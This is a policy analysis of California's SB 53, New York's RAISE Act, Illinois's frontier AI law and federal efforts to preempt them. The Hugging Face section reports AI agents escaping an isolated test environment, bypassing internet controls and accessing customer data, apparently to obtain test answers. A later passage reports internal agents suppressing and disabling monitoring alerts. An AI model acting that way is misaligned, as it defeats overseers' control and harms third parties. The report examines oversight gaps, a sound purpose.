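A dispute over compliance began within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required at that risk level (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined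 high cyber ability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability.

The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. If the text is ambiguous, the company can choose the reading that suits it and argue that it acted in good faith. A court would have to decide what OpenAI's document meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it.

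### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they had been given. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

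In a 26 August report, OpenAI acknowledged that the experimental models had bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definitions, the loss-of-control category did not apply because nobody was killed or injured, although OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The damage was far below $1 billion, so it did not qualify as catastrophic harm. The weights category covers access to a frontier model's own weights, and it also requires an injury.

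The deception category is the hardest to dismiss. The agents defeated OpenAI's containment during a test designed to measure hacking, not attempts to escape. But to be reportable under this category, an incident must involve deception aimed at the developer and show materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the escape met that standard, and the developer makes the first judgement.

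SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident. Its definition of a safety incident included events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, and listed a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have approved the earlier bill.

Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day deadline would also have had a weakness, because it runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of this one only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Poor monitoring therefore gives a company more time to report. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they detect incidents, but not to detect them promptly.

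### The investigation and the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had other powers. He announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of an inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI and its models. Bonta also had an earlier agreement with the company, having cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025 on binding conditions that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report.

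California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

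Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies being evasive. Its spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

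The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, general laws that long predate frontier AI, but not SB 53. One likely reason is the difference in remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations, while SB 53's main sanction is a fine.

Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement.

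According to Boone, OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack was, because the monitoring was OpenAI's own. Whether OpenAI had to report it still depends on how much it raised catastrophic risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did so because incident reports are confidential.

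Like California, Alabama acted without relying on a frontier AI law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* described a subpoena issued in August under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The subpoena asked for details of any other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models and demanded the names of everyone who had raised a safety concern. General consumer protection laws gave two states, one led by Democrats and one by Republicans, a way to investigate. But employees may be slower to raise concerns if they expect a state to collect their names, whereas SB 53's whistleblower rules are meant to encourage them to speak up.

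### Carnegie's assessment of the law

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the fullest review of the law in November 2026. The review, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), defends SB 53's basic design. Regulating AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules.

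The Hugging Face incident complicates this argument. Such a law should produce exactly this kind of evidence, yet the mandatory reporting channel did not cover it. The state learned of the 80 incidents through an investigation, which is slower than mandatory reporting and begins only after something has alerted the attorney general. Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism, concluding that California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents and must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

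They also treat some basic questions as still open a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Verification is the weaker half of the policy so far. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they can comply by disclosing that none did.

Some of the report's contributors have since joined the organisations it concerns. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Another writer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic and co-led the working group that originated the "trust but verify" approach. This gives the report unusual expertise, but its favourable view of the basic design does not come from detached outsiders.

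### The "speed limits" bill

Bonta and Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, proposed a much stronger law in early December 2026. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* described it as imposing "speed limits" on AI. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to AI self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Developers would also publish monthly reports, verified by independent evaluators, on how much computing power they devote to safety and to advancing capabilities.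 Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

The bill would fill two of SB 53's gaps by limiting what a company does with an unreleased model and requiring someone outside the company to check its reports. It would also require an emergency management agency to judge every three months how fast AI research can safely go, which is a lot to ask of such an agency. A cap on computing power gives developers more reason to move research out of California than a duty to publish documents does. Companies would probably go to court over whether the state could apply the cap to a California company's data centre in Texas.

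On 7 December, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported on a legislative package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The shutdown plans would revive an idea from SB 1047. The legislature must still pass the bills and the governor must sign them before they become law, and Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027.

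### SB 53 as a hedge

SB 53 clearly binds US developers. Most of the leading companies have their headquarters in California, and the law applies whether or not they have released a model. It also makes a large developer's framework legally binding, which Biden's order never did. But it replaces only part of that order. Developers do not have to give California advance notice of a training run, full red-team results or a list of their large computing clusters.

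The law covers models reasonably well for now, although its fixed computing threshold will become outdated. It is poor at covering events. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the state itself judged that the law's first major case fell outside all four.

Enforcement is the least certain part of the law. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. A public finding that a company broke its own safety framework might matter more. Focal News reported in December that Bonta's office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, but his lawsuit against OpenAI is stronger evidence of his willingness to use older laws than of SB 53's force.

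The law's greatest strength as a hedge is that only Congress or a court could remove it. Developers can meet its incident-reporting duty through a federal standard, but only if California's Office of Emergency Services designates that standard as at least substantially equivalent.

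## New York and Illinois: copying the law and adding to it

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill was stricter than SB 53, but New York then rewrote it to match the California law and added a regulator with power to make rules. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a third law based on SB 53 and added a mandatory audit.

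### How the RAISE Act lost its limit on releases

Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator from Brooklyn, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2025. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from crimes by a model acting with little human intervention. The bill would also have required developers to get an outside audit every year.

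The bill lost the audit and its whistleblower protections before the New York State Senate voted on 12 June, but it kept the ban on dangerous releases. The version the Senate passed also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. On the day of the vote, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safeguards to the seatbelts and airbags that parents expect in a car.

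Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes legal analysis, lawmakers had agreed to approve her changes to it in the new year. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, since the bill did not define an unreasonable risk, and a developer might have learned what the phrase meant only in court. But the amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 deleted the limit rather than making it more specific, and replaced the whole text with a close copy of SB 53.

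| Subject | Bill of March 2025 | Bill passed in June 2025 | Act in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | No release | No release | No limit on release |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | None |
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $100 million spent on training computation | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
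| Maximum penalty | 5% of the cost of training computation, then 15% for repeat violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to change conduct | Yes | Yes | None |
| Dedicated regulator | None | None | Yes |

New York now requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's need only describe how they approach it. The bill's sponsors count this difference among New York's additions in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

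The move from spending to revenue gave New York the same gap as California, because a laboratory that spends heavily on training but sells nothing does not have to publish a safety plan, although the June bill would have required one. The June bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, but the Act has no such rule. The amendment went further than the June bill in covering risks to more than 50 people instead of 100.

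The narrower definition of an incident is probably the largest loss. The June bill counted a model acting in ways no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill was originally due to take effect in March 2026, four months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and would probably have required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours. OpenAI could have argued that its experimental agents were outside the law's scope, which covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

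New York's amended Act and the Illinois law have the same scope as California's law and use its four kinds of critical safety incident, word for word. The state officials who judged that the Hugging Face incident fell below California's reporting threshold would have reached the same conclusion under either of the other laws.

### A regulator that developers pay for

New York placed its new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large frontier developers to pay proportionate shares of the office's costs, so its budget does not depend on the state's general revenue.

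A large developer must have a disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company's main owners and three contacts for official inquiries. This is closer to registration than to a licence, because the Act does not let the office refuse a statement on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of the costs. A year's delay would bring $365,000 in daily penalties, which is trivial for a large developer. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public can see which companies accept that the law covers them.

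The office's power to make rules is the more important addition. The office can consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds they would serve safety and transparency. California's agencies can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions. New York might therefore be able to require reports of escapes like the one at Hugging Face without a new law, though a developer could argue in court that the office cannot widen a definition set by the legislature.

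Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. As in California, poor monitoring can delay that moment. The office may pass reports to other governments. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

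New York has set up oversight and enforcement quickly, starting from very little. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, had been head of compliance at an AI security company. Registration opened in November, and the deadline is 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. Attorney General Letitia James, who alone can sue over breaches of the safety and reporting duties, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

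The same month, the state launched a research centre to study whether AI systems are safe and secure, CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reported. If New York could test models itself, it would depend less on what developers chose to disclose, but the RAISE Act gives it no right of access to those models.

### Illinois and the audit that New York dropped

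Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts had introduced frontier AI bills in 2025, but neither state had enacted one by the time Illinois did.

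The audit requirement had already failed in two other states. New York removed it from the RAISE Act before the June vote. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of SB 53 that required annual audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. Illinois enacted the requirement a little over a year after New York dropped it. Much of the Illinois wording closely follows the New York bill of March 2025, including the requirement that auditors assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance.

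The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which may not depend on the result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety, but Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones. As with audits of company accounts, an auditor who wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient.

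Auditors check whether the developer complied with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. A different part covers incident reports, so auditors examine them only indirectly, through the framework's account of how the company identifies and responds to incidents. Auditors may see unredacted documents, but the company can require them to read these on its premises and can restrict their notes.

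None of this requires the auditor to test a model or judge whether it is safe. A company with a weak framework can pass by following it. The audit would be more useful where a company's promises are firm but their meaning is in dispute. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could rely only on the company's public documents. An auditor in Illinois would have to state in writing whether the company had substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviation.

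The report must also name the people who carried out the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest and describe the methods used, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials who ask for more can still get only a redacted version. The New York bill of March 2025 would have let the attorney general read the full report.

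Illinois phases in the other duties. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and large developers must register and pay fees from that day. Developers must report incidents to the emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Illinois does not require a published safety framework until 2028. The public will therefore not see an audit required by state law until about three years after Trump revoked Biden's order.

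### How a federal standard could replace a state duty

All three laws contain a federal equivalence clause. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains the procedure step by step.

Suppose the Commerce Department publishes guidance asking developers to report serious incidents to CAISI within ten days. California's Office of Emergency Services could recognise the guidance by regulation, provided it covered much the same incidents, because ten days is stricter than California's 15-day limit. New York and Illinois would find it hard to justify doing the same, since both require a report within 72 hours.

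A developer could then choose the federal route by filing a declaration with California and reporting to CAISI. As long as it followed the guidance, it would satisfy California's rule on incident reports.

If the developer then took 12 days to report, it would meet California's own 15-day deadline but still break California law. CAISI could not punish it for ignoring voluntary guidance, but California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. State law would thus attach a penalty to a voluntary federal standard that carried none.

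| Feature of the clause | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of a qualifying federal standard | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reports | Incident reports | The whole Act |
| Federal standard must require audits | No | No | Yes |
| State must receive copies of federal reports | No | Yes | No |

The last row matters because a developer that chose the federal route in California would no longer have to tell the state about incidents. The attorney general would then depend on the federal government, or on a leak, to learn of a breach. New York closed this gap by requiring developers to send the state a copy of the federal report at the same time.

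The clauses also offer some protection if Washington reverses its policy again. If Commerce withdrew its guidance, California and New York would have to revoke their recognition of it, and developers would again have to report to the state, without a vote in either legislature. The protection could be delayed, though, because officials might take months to revoke a regulation.

States include such clauses mainly to avoid implied preemption, in which federal law displaces a state law even though Congress has not said so, for example because a company cannot obey both or because the state rule obstructs a federal aim. A developer that satisfies the state by obeying a recognised federal standard faces no conflict, and Morrison Foerster calls the clauses a "safety valve" that makes implied preemption less likely. They do not protect against an explicit override by Congress. Under the text in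 AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The weakness of this protection is that state officials decide what counts as "substantially equivalent". A governor who wanted to please developers, or to end a dispute with the federal government over funding, could have an agency recognise a federal rule that looked equivalent but in practice covered fewer incidents. Developers would have good reason to choose that rule. In California and New York this would weaken only incident reporting, and the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports would remain. In Illinois a developer could follow the federal standard instead of the whole Act, but only if that standard required audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and the federal government has no such requirement.

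Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly had a much looser clause. It would have excused a developer from certain duties if the developer already had a similar safety protocol and either made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency or accepted the safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act. The federal option would have made state law depend on arrangements that a president can end, while the European option would have given developers a substitute that the federal government does not control.

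### Whether three similar laws are safer than one

GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes Hochul as saying that New York's law creates "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), also welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards less patchwork policy. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had suggested in October that coordination could strengthen the two laws against preemption.

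The argument is sound but limited. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation, and that complaint is weaker when a company can write one safety framework for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common regulatory model, while Levi and colleagues still call the result a patchwork. Both descriptions fit, because the laws share definitions and documents but differ in their deadlines, regulators, fees and audits.

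The copies add less safety if the same event could bring down all three laws. Suppose each law has a 30 percent chance of falling during a presidential term. If the three risks were independent, the chance of all three laws falling would be less than 3 percent. If the laws could only fall together, the chance would still be 30 percent, and the second and third laws would add no safety.

Copying the law helps a great deal against failures within a single state, because these are close to independent from one state to the next. If California elected a governor who ignored SB 53, or cut the budget of the agency that runs it, New York and Illinois would still require the same companies to publish and report.

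Having similar laws in three states protects only partly against a lawsuit. California, New York and Illinois are in different federal appeals circuits, so a ruling against California's law would not bind courts in the other two circuits unless it came from the Supreme Court. But the laws' wording is almost the same, so a company that persuaded one court that compulsory safety frameworks violate free speech could make the same argument in the others.

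The copies give no legal protection against Congress. A single sentence overriding state rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models would end all three laws, and the shared definitions make that sentence easier to draft. The copies do give political protection, because California, New York and Illinois hold 95 of the 435 House seats. Not every member from those states would defend the laws, though, and eight from California opposed SB 1047.

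The copied provisions are strongest when federal policy has not turned against them, which is when a hedge matters least. The additions in New York and Illinois are worth more because they create new duties, but they are also the parts most exposed to a federal compromise. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. A federal law built on the shared text would keep the frameworks and incident reports. If it also stopped states from going further, it would end New York's power to add rules and the Illinois audit, perhaps before the first audit report was signed.

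## How the federal executive has tried to stop state AI laws

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above conflicting state law. An executive order can override conflicting state law only when it rests on a power that Congress or the Constitution has given the president. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump named no statute that would let him override state AI laws. He told federal agencies to use their existing powers to sue states, attach conditions to grants and open regulatory proceedings. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress itself displaced the state rules.

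In the order, Trump objected that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He also singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results.

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
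| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished on 22 June |
| Commerce Department | Make states with listed laws ineligible for leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | States still lacked full guidance on 30 September |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposal released on 1 July |
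| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Still waiting for the list on 22 June |

### The litigation task force

The attorney general set up the AI Litigation Task Force in a one-page memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The attorney general or a deputy chairs it, and its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division.

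Trump's order told the task force to challenge state laws "including, if appropriate" those on the Commerce list, so it did not have to wait for a referral. In April the Justice Department went to court against Colorado although Commerce had published no list. JD Supra is therefore too strict in saying that the task force can change what companies must do only after Commerce refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court blocks the law.

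### Colorado gives way

Colorado's SB24-205 was the only state AI law that Trump named in his order (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It required companies that develop AI systems, or use them for important decisions such as hiring, to prevent the systems from discriminating. It did not address catastrophic risk. The legislature had already postponed it once, and it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

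Elon Musk's xAI sued in federal district court in Colorado on 9 April to invalidate the state's AI law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) notes that xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case and filed its own complaint. Proskauer thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order.

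The Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. Its press release gave two objections. The first was that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group that nobody intended. For example, a lender's AI system might approve 60 percent of applicants from one group and 40 percent from another without using race as an input. In the department's view, a duty to prevent such gaps pushes the company to discriminate on purpose. The second objection was that the law exempted some forms of discrimination intended to increase diversity.

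Colorado had a serious argument against the equal-protection claim. Federal employment law has restricted unintentional disparate impact since the 1970s, and a company can often narrow a gap by fixing bad data, without treating anyone differently by race. But instead of making that argument in court, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department intervened, 15 days after xAI sued, according to a commentary published by the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The court blocked enforcement three days later. Because the state had already accepted a pause, the order is weak evidence of how a court would rule on the claim.

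The legislature then repealed and replaced the law. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) dates Colorado's new requirements to May. The replacement uses existing federal and state civil rights laws as the standard for judging bias in areas such as housing, jobs and lending, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

It is hard to say how much of this the federal government caused. The lawsuit added pressure, but Colorado legislators were already trying to amend and delay the law before xAI sued. WLF credits the task force with its first win, but the Justice Department did not answer Axios when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work. In June the Associated Press still reported no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to take a state to court over an AI law, which is correct only if joining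 xAI's lawsuit does not count.

xAI could show that Colorado's law would harm it directly. If the federal government sued another state alone, it would need a different basis for being in court, and Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, writing for WLF, expects it to face greater challenges in such cases. Each lawsuit also deals with only one law. The equal protection claim may have made Colorado an especially easy target, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private lawsuits that allege discrimination by race or sex. The attorney general could not use that provision against a law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans.

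Cooper, Weaver and colleagues thought the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado AI Act could encourage private challenges to other state laws (*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

xAI also sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" technology, AI tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image. In August 2026 the Justice Department supported the company again, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. This time it filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's opinion without making the government a party. The court can ignore it, and the filing did not suspend the law.

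The choice of target is surprising because the White House had said it would leave alone state laws that protect children and consumers, according to the Associated Press, and people who make fake nude images often choose children as their victims. Trump's order lists exemptions, including one for child safety, but they limit only the legislation that his advisers were to propose to Congress. They do not restrict the task force, so a state cannot rely on them to prevent a Justice Department lawsuit.

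### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce list was meant to give the other agencies targets. Trump told the department to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which are mostly about disclosure.

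In February 2026, Republican Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York tried to get New York onto the list by writing to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Colorado's law and the RAISE Act (Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). They warned that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American leadership in AI.

The threat to withhold broadband money depended on the list. Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme to bring fast internet to places without it, and about $21 billion was left over after states had planned their networks. Trump ordered Commerce to declare states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Divided equally among the programme's 56 states and territories, the $21 billion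 would come to about $375 million each.

On 6 March the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which runs the programme, postponed its guidance to study the comments it had received (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). Four days later House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) wrote to the agency that it had no power to limit how states used the funds, because Congress had deliberately allowed a broad range of uses. The agency's head, Arielle Roth, told a House hearing at the end of June that the guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)).

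A new round of bidding for part of the remaining BEAD money came in early September, with other uses left to a later update (Neenan (2026), in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use the rest (Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). According to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, the state accepted its funding around the start of November but disputed the attached conditions. The state rules it said it still wanted to enforce, on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve every customer, do not concern AI.

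The delay has hurt states with and without AI laws, so it gives a legislature little reason to avoid passing one. A formal condition could also be challenged in court. In 2018 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers, because Congress had not authorised the condition.

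Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants and consider letting a state with an existing AI law keep its grant only if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. Only California's attorney general can sue over breaches of SB 53's reporting and disclosure rules, so such an agreement would leave those rules on the books but unenforced. As of June, the Associated Press had seen no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state over its AI laws.

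### The FCC and FTC proceedings

Of the order's tools, the FCC proceeding is closest in subject to the state frontier laws. Trump told the FCC's chairman to consider "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting State laws". Such a standard could replace much of SB 53 and would restore a federal duty of the kind that Trump abolished in January 2025. It might also satisfy the federal equivalence clauses in the state laws. But the FCC's 90 days start only when Commerce publishes its list. The agency's authority is also doubtful, because Congress gave it power over wire and radio communications, not the training of AI models.

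The FTC got further with a proposal based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. FTC (2026) reasons that a company deceives its customers if it secretly steers an AI system towards ideological goals. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that this would hold even if the company did so to comply with a state law. The commission therefore concludes that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Both commissioners who voted approved the proposal, although Colorado had by then replaced the law they used as their example.

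Much of the reasoning fails on its own terms. If the deception lies in hiding the goal, the company can tell customers about the goal and obey both laws. In comments urging the FTC to drop the statement, State Attorneys General (2026) argued that it is wrong to assume AI outputs are naturally neutral and reliable, and that the FTC had misunderstood how federal and state consumer protection laws fit together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the statement would make the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place (EFF, 2026).

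Even a final statement would not bind a court. TechFreedom (2026) warned in March that the White House was counting on states to accept the statement and stop enforcing or passing AI laws. The group quoted FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who has said that agencies overreach when they announce rules in supposedly nonbinding statements. The proposal was open for comment until 31 July 2026.

The FTC's theory would be a poor fit for SB 53 in any case. A developer does not make a false statement when its model refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they limit such risks, which is the kind of disclosure the FTC complains is missing.

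### Pressure on Republican-led states

The White House has also pressured state legislators directly. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described officials intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills they disliked, and called this a "whack-a-mole" approach in place of a federal policy.

The White House's clearest attempt to stop a state AI law came in February 2026, when it told a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was categorically opposed to House Bill 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill did not pass. Such an objection needs no legal authority and leaves nothing for a court to review. It works only on legislators who want to stay on good terms with the president, so it has little effect in California, New York or Illinois. It will probably confine laws like California's SB 53 to states led by Democrats, which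 makes them easier for a Republican Congress to override.

Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, kept pushing for AI legislation after Trump signed the order. In September 2026 the state sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This would be a stronger restriction than any in SB 53.

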